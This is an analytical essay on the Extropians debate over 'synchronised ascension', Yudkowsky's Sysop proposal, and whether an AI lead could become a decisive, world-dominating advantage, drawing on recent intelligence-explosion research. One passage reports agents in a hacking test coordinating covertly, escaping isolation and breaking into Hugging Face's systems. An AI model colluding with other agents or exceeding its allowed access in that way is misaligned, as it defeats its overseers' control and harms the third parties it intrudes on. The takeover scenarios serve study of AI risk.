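# Should AI developers ascend together? Head starts, legitimacy and fair access to transformative technology

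## The proposal that a project team should transcend at the same moment

Synchronised ascension is the idea that the people who develop a technology for becoming superhumanly intelligent should all use it on themselves at the same moment, so that none of them gets a head start. A contributor who signed as "den Otter" argued for it between 1998 and 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) but at the time wanted to build a superhuman AI first and let it upgrade humans. Much of their argument concerned speculative engineering, but the underlying question was about power. If whoever becomes superintelligent first can do as they like with everyone else, is it any safer for a group to get there together?

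### The list and its vocabulary

Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the institute's mailing list was perhaps more important than its conferences. Many people first encountered transhumanism there, the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. More's version was clearly libertarian, which helps explain the arguments about ascension, since den Otter could count on an audience that disliked being ruled by anybody.

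Bostrom, who co-founded a rival transhumanist association, writes that the quality of postings on such lists varied ("putting it mildly"), though the best were well ahead of the printed literature. The posts about ascension were quick replies between enthusiasts, full of jokes and asides about a television series on vampires. Nobody reviewed them, and neither man had any of the technology to test his claims on.

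Uploading means moving a human mind onto a computer. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in sufficient detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running a model of the whole network on a powerful machine. The resulting mind is an upload. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive. Den Otter thought scanning produced a mere copy, of no use to the person scanned, and preferred to replace the brain gradually with hardware. Intelligence enhancement, "IA" in the list's shorthand, covered more modest steps such as brain implants.

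The Singularity was the upheaval that members expected superhuman intelligence to cause. Bostrom traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine, which could then do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The word "Power" came from his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The glossary on the *Transhuman Page* defines it as "a posthuman entity of tremendous intelligence and capability", possibly the result of transcending. To transcend, or ascend, was to become vastly more intelligent than any human.

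Good's argument suggests why the order of arrival might matter, since a mind that improves itself also gets better at improving itself. Den Otter also thought that a superintelligence would have no rational reason to tolerate competitors and would care about humans roughly as much as humans care about ants. In a message reproduced in Yudkowsky's *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999), More called omnipotence a fantasy and argued that even ultraintelligent beings would gain from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter could not imagine why something able to reshape its own mind and body at will would need peers. If More was right, a team that came second would lose fairly little, and there would be less reason to insist on a simultaneous start.

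### From a "Singularity Club" to synchronised ascension

The proposal first appears in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (den Otter, 1998), posted on 9 September 1998. Yudkowsky had argued that delay was pointless because humanity would sooner or later have to choose between a Singularity and extinction. Den Otter replied that upgrading humans would probably take longer than building an AI but was worth the wait, especially if people could shelter in space from any war in the meantime. Den Otter's reason was that people who enhance themselves keep some control, while anyone who starts a Singularity with an AI hands it over.

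He therefore wanted transhumanists to watch the relevant technologies, get rich by any effective means and set up their own research facility. He called this a "Singularity Club" and thought joining was rational for both egoists and altruists. Almost as an afterthought, he added that the members would watch one another until uploading worked, then all upload and receive their enhancements "at the same time", after which "all bets are off".

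Yudkowsky objected that each round of brain enhancement would take a decade or more, because it had to begin in infancy to have a real effect. He also expected the first enhanced humans to build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Den Otter did not really contest this, but answered that people should ask which route was safer, and that at least they knew what humans were like.

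In March 1999 den Otter gave a specific reason for transcending simultaneously. He wanted no Power to arrive before he did, but Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, had pointed out that somebody has to be first, and that if everyone guards against this, nobody ever uploads. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) agreed that somebody would be first, but said it could be a small "contract group which transcends simultaneously". Each member would then have, at least in theory, an equal chance.

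Lorrey proposed vetting the candidates with lie detectors and making them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that skilled liars would pass and that the rich could bribe the examiners. Even an honest pass would prove little, he argued, because ascending might change a person's ethics unpredictably, and the kindest candidate could become a genocidal Power. He therefore preferred to deny everybody the lead. But the same change could presumably lead someone to break the contract, so the team could rely on it only until the moment of uploading. Den Otter more or less admitted this, writing that he had no idea what would happen next.

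He repeated the plan in July 1999, now as a direct alternative to AI. He proposed to concentrate on uploading and, once it worked, to "upload everyone involved in the project simultaneously". He called this "far from ideal" but said it would give at least some people a fighting chance of becoming posthuman. In the thread *Re: longevity vs singularity* he accepted that uploading was probably harder than conscious AI, and concluded from this that people should put extra effort into uploading and strongly discourage conscious AI.

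Brown (1999), in *RE: longevity vs singularity*, thought that uploading was much harder than its supporters realised. Brown recommended neural interfaces and brain implants, which would bring some benefit early on and make uploading a gradual transition. By the time anyone could upload a complete human, Brown expected a significant fraction of the population to be running mostly in software already. Brown did not say so, but this is awkward for den Otter's proposal, because a team whose members upload gradually, over years, has no single moment at which to transcend together.

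Yudkowsky (1999) replied the next day, in *Re: IA vs. AI*, with an argument based on when he expected each technology to arrive. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom and could also build weapons, to become possible in 2015, followed by superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. Ordinary people would get access to uploading only around 2060. A synchronised Singularity would therefore require someone to hold off war and rival AI projects for decades, which he considered absurd. The dates were guesses with no calculation shown, and by the following March he was calling a self-improving AI before 2015 a realistic possibility. Neither the nanotechnology nor the superhuman AI arrived by the dates he had forecast.

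Over several days of argument, den Otter described the group he imagined. It hardly mattered to him whether it had six hundred or six thousand people, so long as they uploaded together and a security system stopped anyone from "ascending on the sly". Several superintelligences would then come into being at once, and he thought they were more likely to compromise than to fight. Yudkowsky asked how anybody would keep so many minds level afterwards. In *Re: IA vs. AI* on 1 August 1999, den Otter suggested that non-sentient AIs might manage it up to a point. "Sooner or later it's every upload for himself", he conceded, so he was promising the members only an equal start.

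Den Otter stated the proposal most compactly on 12 November 1999, in *Re: Posthumans in Nature* (den Otter, 1999). Yudkowsky had credited him with being the only person consistent enough to admit that anyone who did not want AIs to transcend should not want any other person to transcend either. Den Otter replied that the real implication was "not wanting anyone or anything else to have a head start". Since it was unlikely that anyone could become a Power alone, he wrote, "synchronized ascension of the project team is the obvious solution". His argument combines two different considerations, that each member needs the others' help to succeed and that each has reason to fear the others if they succeed first.

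Yudkowsky then offered, half joking, to run the whole team through the uploading machinery, start them all together and walk away. They could also upload him as a judge, who would keep the others in step without being upgraded himself, or he would write an AI to do it. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, noted that Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in such a program's code, so the plan would again depend on trust. Den Otter still liked the compromise and called for an "ascension initiative" open to people with any motive, whether to save the world or simply to benefit themselves. In the same message of 1 December, he accepted that gradually merging brain and hardware might avoid many of the risks of synchronised uploading, which brought him somewhat closer to Brown's position.

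### Yudkowsky's alternative

Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code until it became a Power, before a war made the attempt impossible. He did not promise that humans would survive the result. In his July 1999 message about dates, he reminded the list that he had "openly declared that my first allegiance is not to humanity". Five days later, in another *Re: IA vs. AI* post (1999), he put the probability that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%. Den Otter had compared him to a man punching holes in a sinking ship when he should be building a life raft. Yudkowsky gladly took up the image, replying that there was no raft, that "Humanity *will* sink", and that the best hope was to embrace the change and grow.

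This rested on a moral argument, which Yudkowsky reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). The argument was that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do, and one can act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to find that meaning, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that was right or nothing was. The older Yudkowsky finds many errors in this argument, including the unexamined assumption that whatever logic compels any mind to act must be what humans mean by "right".

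On 12 March 2000 Yudkowsky asked den Otter to resume the discussion, this time with a plan meant to appeal to someone who cared mainly about surviving. He called it the Sysop Mind, after the system operator who runs a shared computer (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*). The Sysop would be an AI that carried out a set of initial instructions for lack of anything better to do. It would offer every human the chance to upload and upgrade, and it would prevent them from harming one another. To do so it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them and have either much stronger physical defences or control of the only channel through which they could act on the outside world. People could do anything that didn't conflict with its rules as easily as if they were the Sysop themselves.

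Yudkowsky's scheme addresses den Otter's problem by giving a machine a permanent head start and relying on its goals, rather than by making sure that nobody has a head start. Den Otter (2000) challenged this in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, asking "Who monitors the Sysop?" He warned that a design flaw or a simple glitch could turn it against people who could no longer resist it. He also asked how members of the list would react if a government proposed to fit everyone with a chip that corrected harmful behaviour, and why the same arrangement should become acceptable once a superintelligence ran it.

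He proposed instead that a "dumb" computer, with no mind of its own, run the upload sequence after tests on animals. The participants could then be launched into space in separate capsules, or share a single machine and fight or merge there. He also suggested a compromise in which artificial minds would bring everyone to about the same level, boosting some and slowing others, and then shut themselves down. He would accept a Sysop in an acute emergency, but only a temporary one.

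Yudkowsky, answering the same day in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), thought the comparison with government failed because evolution had made humans corruptible and nothing comparable would act on an AI. He then argued that den Otter's group would end up wanting a Sysop anyway. Unless physics happened to favour defence, a thousand new Powers in space would fight until one was left. They would need a peace treaty, and since they could not trust one another to enforce it, the clever course would be to build a neutral system that did. The reply rests on an insecure view of AI motives, since the same message begins by recording that both men regarded those motives as a coin flip. He also treated the protection of humans as a default, to apply if the AI discovered no objective morality that told it to do something else.

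On 14 March, Yudkowsky sought a consensus in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) by comparing the odds of survival under each plan. He gave the Sysop at least 30%, a number he soon admitted he had made up. Den Otter gave some ground the next day in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), agreeing that the two plans were converging "for the time being anyway" and that the main issue was now how intelligent the Sysop should be. To keep the peace, he preferred mutual deterrence, in which nuclear powers refrain from attack because each could destroy the other. By 26 March, in his last *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* post (2000), Yudkowsky was objecting that upgrading is a runaway process which no group could keep in step.

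*Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the Sysop more fully, as a single operating system underlying the whole Solar System. As an alternative, Yudkowsky considers a world of many independent superintelligences, each with its own community and rules. He compares it to turning over a deck of cards, in which most of the AIs may be good but sooner or later an aggressor turns up and swallows everyone who lacks perfect defences. And if defences were perfect, nobody could rescue people tortured by their community's rulers. The book is more tentative than the emails. It leaves the choice of a Sysop to the AI because that choice depends on facts its programmers may not know.

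By then his views had started to shift. In Yudkowsky (2008), *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He thought this was a small flaw in his theory, but trying to fix it forced him to think in detail about how to give a machine a morality. The larger change came in late 2002. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and seeing that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He decided he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build such an AI safely. His remarks of 1999 and 2000 are therefore better evidence of what the debate was like than of what he came to believe.

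### Two meanings of ascending together

Den Otter meant literally that the builders themselves would become superhuman, at the same moment, in one project, under an agreement they had all joined. In a looser sense, developers might also ascend together if several companies built AI systems that reached the superhuman level at about the same time, while their staff remained human.

Den Otter's worry about head starts applies to companies as readily as to uploads, but much of the rest of his case does not. An upload who becomes a Power has no separate machine to control, whereas a company is powerful only as long as its AI does what the company wants. Two companies at the same level could both lose control. Den Otter rejected the AI route for this reason, telling Yudkowsky in March 2000 that nanotechnology and uploading were tools but a superhuman AI had a mind of its own. He also wanted to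 experience the ascent in person, and equal progress between companies would not give their engineers that experience. Separate companies also have no shared mechanism for advancing at the same moment. They can at most match their pace over months or years, each relying on what the others disclose.

The list came close to the looser sense once. On 18 March 2000 den Otter, again in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), suggested that if people were going to build a Sysop anyway, they should build several at once, "say, 3-10, depending on the costs". The Sysops would check one another like the redundant computers on an airliner, and only commands that won a majority vote would go through. He added that the first thing they did might be to try to assassinate one another.

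## When a head start becomes a permanent advantage

Den Otter's case for transcending together assumes that whoever comes second stays second, or fares worse. But a head start only means reaching a capability before others, whether or not they reach it later, and most head starts wear off. For example, the first hospital to own a new kind of scanner loses its lead once neighbouring hospitals buy one.

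Inequality can last without anybody holding anybody else back. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of the American economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one. If both keep growing at the same percentage rate, the American economy will still be about eight times as large in a century.

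A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevent everyone else from catching up. The idea comes from Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages that would let a country, a company or any other actor "achieve complete world domination".

A head start becomes permanent only if three conditions hold. Growth must compound, so that being ahead makes the leader advance faster. The leader must be able to keep its gains to itself, since a rival who can copy them need not repeat the work. It must also be able to block others, because a slow rival may otherwise eventually reach the same capabilities.

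### Growth that feeds on itself

A small model shows how the first condition works. Let x stand for an actor's capability, including its capability to improve itself, and suppose that

dx/dt = x^(1+b).

The left side is the speed at which x grows. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, x^b, so b determines whether that rate depends on how large x is. Suppose two actors each grow according to this equation, without trading with or copying each other. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, a head start of ten per cent.

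| b | Time | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 36 | 36.6 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.99 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

When b is zero, both actors grow at the same percentage rate whatever their size, and the ratio stays at 1.1, as with the American and British economies. When b is positive, the larger actor grows at a higher percentage rate, which makes it larger still and raises its rate again, so even a tiny lead eventually becomes huge. When b is negative, each gain makes the next one proportionally harder to get. The leader meets this difficulty first, so the ratio drifts towards 1 and even a large lead becomes trivial in proportion. The sign of b therefore matters more than the size of the original lead.

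The delay between the two actors, however, stays constant. Both move along the same curve, and in all three cases the follower reaches each level roughly a tenth of a unit of time after the leader. b affects how much the leader gains during that delay. A rival that stays exactly three months behind for years can therefore start out nearly level with the leader and end up far less capable.

The case b = 1 arises naturally in a toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the model, AIs do the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. A rival who started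 six months late would have completed three by then.

Growth cannot actually become infinite, and much of Ord's paper concerns what would happen instead. Improvement comes in rounds, because each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth can be extremely fast but can never reach infinity, however much each round contributes. Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would accelerate while machines took over from humans and the rounds got shorter, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and then level off near some ceiling. The chips, the training data or the type of algorithm might set that ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself.

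If two actors followed this path a fixed interval apart, the ratio between them would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential growth, and shrink again near the ceiling, where the leader has almost stopped growing and the follower has not. The exception is if the two have different ceilings, which Ord leaves open. Growth that feeds on itself can thus make the leader enormously superior for a time, but to make the advantage permanent, the leader has to use it before it fades.

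### Whether one project can pull away from the rest

In Bostrom's account, whether a head start becomes a decisive advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far apart competing projects usually are. If the transition takes days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leading project will finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be in the middle of it at once, and any one of them is much less likely to gain a decisive advantage.

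The economist Robin Hanson had criticized the idea of a lone runaway project well before Bostrom's book appeared. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in late 2008, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to a sudden, rapid increase in an AI's capabilities.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret and use each version to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968.

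In "Friendly Teams", posted on 15 November 2008, Hanson wrote that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson did not think a few missing insights explained the failure, and he doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained power by improving its own tools, and he asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

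The next day Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap grows if earlier wins help with later ones, if a few crucial choices decide the quality of the product, or if the first to arrive can easily seize a resource and defend it. It shrinks if competitors buy from one another, share standards or learn what the others are doing. Hanson thought information had come to leak much more easily over history. This was his main explanation for why farming and industry had produced far less unequal results than the origin of life, whose winner seems to have left no trace of any competitor. In the model above, the x that feeds growth would then belong to a whole economy, and its members would grow more or less together.

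Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some, stressing "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He believed that this, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the system doing the designing. He also argued that sharing depends on what people are competing for. Engelbart could safely show the mouse to fellow scientists, but projects with different values racing for a single prize have strong reasons to keep their work secret. An AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could also defend them against other AIs, while someone with a good idea can't defend it from competitors in the same way.

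Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Both men had to argue mostly from precedent, and there were few precedents. Engelbart's story is good evidence that clever tools are not enough, but his loop always depended on people who learned at ordinary human speed, so it could not show what happens when people are no longer part of it.

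Hanson and Yudkowsky cleared up one confusion, between having a decisive advantage and using it. Hanson had at first described a competitor that severely dominates the others as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than every other might not want to kill people or give them orders. Den Otter, who expected any Power to remove its competitors, would have found little reassurance in this distinction.

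### Keeping the gains and shutting others out

The Forethought post applies the same dispute to countries. It starts from the positive-b case, in which the biggest economy grows fastest and ends up producing more than 99% of the world's output, and then discusses what might prevent this.

Trade makes it harder for one country to turn a head start into a permanent lead, because countries that trade extensively grow together. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not pull away alone, because the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It would also have to manage without some foreign suppliers, and no country can currently make advanced computer chips by itself. Forethought suggests that a country might accept even a threefold drop in output if it expected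 its economy to soon double every few weeks, because it would quickly make up the loss.

A Forethought post takes copying more seriously. Copying a technology costs less than discovering it, which is one reason Japan and later China could grow faster than the United States for decades. A lead in AI is also vulnerable to copying. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Companies that sell access to a model also give rivals its outputs to train on, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. To stop all this, a government would have to forbid its companies to make profitable sales. The post tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted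 effort to prevent copying, and its author is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would stop once AIs did the research. No human would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a company of AIs, and the company could keep its AIs from leaking more easily than an industry can keep its staff from leaking. On this view, even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps only months, might outgrow everyone else if the others did not attack it or cut off its trade.

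This is a reasonable point about spies, but knowledge can also leak through products. Forethought expects that AIs built in America would earn much of their money by telling workers in, say, German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. It is also not obvious that AIs keep secrets. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

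A coalition that tries to shut others out also risks having some of its own members shut out the rest. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and leave the other forty-nine behind, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Forethought finds this objection interesting but not very strong, because a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its own regions from breaking away. A group of newly made Powers with no common ruler would have neither protection by default.

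If a country got far ahead, its growth would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up, unless it had used its lead to take something they could not get back. Forethought's example is the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the energy in space and keep that share after losing its technical lead. It could block others in this way without attacking them, but only if they did not intervene. Forethought's post deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war first.

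It would be harder for one company to do the same. It might get a monopoly on the best AI by being first to automate AI research, but it would still need machines and factories. Forethought supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of productive physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, that capital would double nine times to $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the whole world today. The author originally expected a doubling time of about a year after human-level AI and thought the company would probably fail, but then added a note that its success looked more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

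### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests

Whether such a burst would happen depends on the sign of b for AI research done by AIs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that global human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that AI cognitive labour is growing more than five hundred times faster. But this growth does not guarantee faster progress if ideas also get harder to find.

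Economists describe this contest with two numbers. The first, λ, measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labour. The second, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. If AIs do all the research, then better software means proportionally more or better researchers, and software progress follows the model above with b = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1.

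Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) concluded from the empirical evidence that the feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, then estimated the ratio for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, work out what these estimates imply. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so b is about 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it, its pace would rise tenfold in roughly a year and a half.

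These estimates are weak. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38, so the data are compatible with a negative b. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because the existing data are poor and the models may have the wrong form. They measured research labour by the number of authors on published papers. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing very fast, and some of what looks like better software may be the effect of more chips, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make the ratio too low. Chan and colleagues add that there may be no explosion if useful experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they do. Ord is more sceptical about extrapolating,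 since outside the simplest equations no finite stretch of data can show whether growth will explode.

The gaps between developers are easier to measure. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report published on 30 September 2026 by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave Google's new model 53 points on the firm's general index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score and its GPT-6.1 Sol had 52. Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier, had scored only 30. A company that had dropped out of the top group could evidently rejoin it within a year, which would be unexpected if leads already tended to grow. However, Google is not a typical straggler, because it has a lot of money and its own chips.

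Chan and colleagues also cite a May 2026 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Anybody can download an open model's trained parameters, so the gap indicates how soon a capability escapes its inventors' control. Hanson would presumably count this as a fast leak. But in the model above, the delay between leader and follower stays constant for every value of b, so we could learn little from a steady four-month delay about whether the leader is pulling away. Suppose that fully automated research began now, with b at 0.39 and a rival four months behind. The rival's software would at first be a little more than half as good as the leader's. By the time the leader's pace had increased tenfold, the rival would still be four months behind, but the leader's software would be about twenty times better than the rival's.

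Test scores do not settle the matter either. Ord points out that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as in chess, where ratings are logarithms of playing strength. Two models a point apart might therefore differ slightly or a great deal. The scores also cover only models that companies have chosen to show to outsiders, while the systems that would drive an explosion are used inside the companies first.

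Companies' reports about their own research are therefore more relevant, and Google's statements seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. On 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

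Much of the disagreement may come from the wording. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. This can happen on a large scale without making the whole process much faster. At Google, AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If people remain involved in that many changes, their speed limits how fast the rest of the work can go. The disagreement may also reflect something that changed between the autumn data and the interview.

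The first explanation fits the view of Chan and colleagues, who wrote in September that the productivity gains from automated research were still too small to set off an explosion, though they thought the newest systems were probably getting close. Google's release schedule fits both explanations. The company launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but its parent, Alphabet, was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a laboratory with that many more chips would probably speed up even if its AIs contributed nothing.

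## The argument for ascending together, premise by premise

If a head start can become permanent, coming second is dangerous. But people who fear coming second have options besides joining a team. They could try to be first themselves, hope that the winner is kind, or build something like the Sysop. Den Otter argued against all three, in scattered replies over about two years. Arranged in order, his argument runs roughly like this:

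1. Whoever ascends alone can dominate everyone else.
2. Nobody can rely on anyone's goodwill after such a change.
3. Nobody can build the technology alone.
4. Members who start level have roughly equal chances and can deter one another.
5. So anyone who values survival should join a team whose members all ascend at once.

### What one Power could do to everyone else

Den Otter and Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about the danger of a lone Power. When another member of the list joked that he would run away, with "dibs on alpha centauri", Yudkowsky replied that he and den Otter both thought this impossible, and that even the Andromeda galaxy "wouldn't be far enough". Den Otter found nanotechnology less frightening than a superintelligence. He thought people could trick or avoid stupid machines that take apart whatever they touch, but a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways through their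 defences.

Max More questioned the motive, pointing out that by den Otter's reasoning adults should keep children ignorant, since educated children grow up to be competitors. More would welcome a richer Africa because it would add massively to the world's ideas and goods, and he thought a superintelligence should welcome new uploads for the same reason. Den Otter answered that peers would bring a superintelligence no benefit but would use up resources, and some might want to destroy it. He concluded that their value to it was negative and that a rational being would try to limit their number.

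Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would not need company, but den Otter's argument does not depend on this claim. More himself conceded that some superintelligences might want to wipe humans out, and that it made sense to face them from a position of strength. If the winner could dominate everyone and nobody knows whether it would, that is reason enough not to be left behind.

The ledger also creates a problem later in the argument. If peers have negative value, every member of a newly ascended team has a motive to get rid of the others. Den Otter's only answer is that a member would lose too much by attacking an equal, so the members' safety depends entirely on deterrence.

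### Whether goodwill would survive

Den Otter thought altruism would probably not outlast the conditions that produced it. He called it a compromise among weak, mortal creatures who need one another, and said it would be useless to a being that can safely eliminate all competition. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced altruism and selfishness as separate adaptations, so a mind that threw out altruism as arbitrary would have just as much reason to throw out the urge to eliminate competitors. This is a good reply to the claim that Powers will certainly be ruthless, but it does not help much against den Otter's argument, which needs only the weaker claim that nobody knows what they will be like.

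In July 1999 Yudkowsky raised a more practical objection. If the first uploads were charitable, joining the second wave would be much safer. He compared the first uploads to suicide volunteers, because a rough scan that destroys the brain would probably come before a perfect one that leaves it intact. People who waited would get a procedure that others had tested, perhaps carried out by a superintelligence.

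Den Otter proposed to reduce the risk by testing on animals and then on people who did not grasp what uploading could do for them. He imagined that keen computer gamers would queue up for the ultimate game. The plan would thus have made ascension safer for people who understood it by putting these test subjects at risk. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would test the later step from upload to Power. Den Otter suggested that an upload could try out different settings on very slow copies of itself, then delete the copies or merge with them, but Yudkowsky wondered whether the copies would object.

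But better testing does not address the objection that everyone else would depend on the first wave's charity. Den Otter insisted that anyone serious about survival had to be in the first wave, because the Singularity would follow immediately. Some of the first wave might choose to uplift everybody else later, but he did not want his life to depend on that choice.

Whether he was right depends on what happens inside the first wave. Suppose a thousand members fight until one remains. Each has a 0.1% chance of being that one, so a bystander does better by waiting if there is more than a 0.1% chance that bystanders survive and the victor then helps them. Even a deep pessimist might grant that much, although the winner of such a fight may be unlikely to help others. If the members keep the peace, joining looks far better than waiting. Distrust of human nature is therefore not enough to defeat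 the second-wave objection, and den Otter also needs some reason to expect peace among the members.

Yudkowsky went further, saying that even from a strictly selfish standpoint he would trust an AI more than an upload, and more than himself. He thought humans faced a much higher risk of insanity, because their minds did not evolve to have their architecture changed. His example was anosognosia, in which damage to the right side of the brain leaves patients paralysed on the left without knowing it. They explain away their failure to move the limb and get angry with anyone who contradicts them. A person whose upgrade had gone wrong might be just as unable to notice. Programmers could design an AI to tolerate change. Yudkowsky said he would not trust any mind, including his own, unless he could see its source code.

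Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the people who had programmed it. He expected bugs, which might grow in unpredictable ways as the program rewrote itself. He also thought somebody might slip in a virus or a set of crude moral laws, or the military might get to the AI first and try to put it in a cruise missile.

Yudkowsky was comparing an unstable human with a well-made AI, while den Otter meant the AI people would actually make. Source code is reassuring only if its readers can tell how the program will behave after rewriting itself many times. Both men called AI motives a coin flip, so neither can have thought that reading the code would settle the matter. Yudkowsky's comparison still weakens den Otter's case for trusting himself. In 1998 den Otter had asked whether Yudkowsky trusted AI more than himself, as if the answer were obvious, but after ascending, the person den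 Otter proposed to trust would have a radically different mind.

### Who the winner "started out" as

Yudkowsky then asked why it matters who the new intelligence "started out" as, if ascending changes people so much that anyone would stop cooperating. If two programs end up in exactly the same state, he saw no reason to care whether the original was den Otter or Bill Gates. This objection uses den Otter's own premise against him, because the more drastically ascension changes people, the less he can trust other members, but also the less reason he has to regard his ascended self as him.

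Den Otter replied that he had changed a great deal since he was two, five or twelve, and in some respects had become the opposite of what he was, but still considered himself the same person. He was not worried so long as he remained conscious and reasonably in control during the change. He argued that a continuous line of experience would connect him to the resulting Power, whereas none connected him to Gates. He later conceded that people might call his attachment to this continuity an irrational prejudice, but said he would accept only a plan that respected it, and Yudkowsky told him to let the attachment go.

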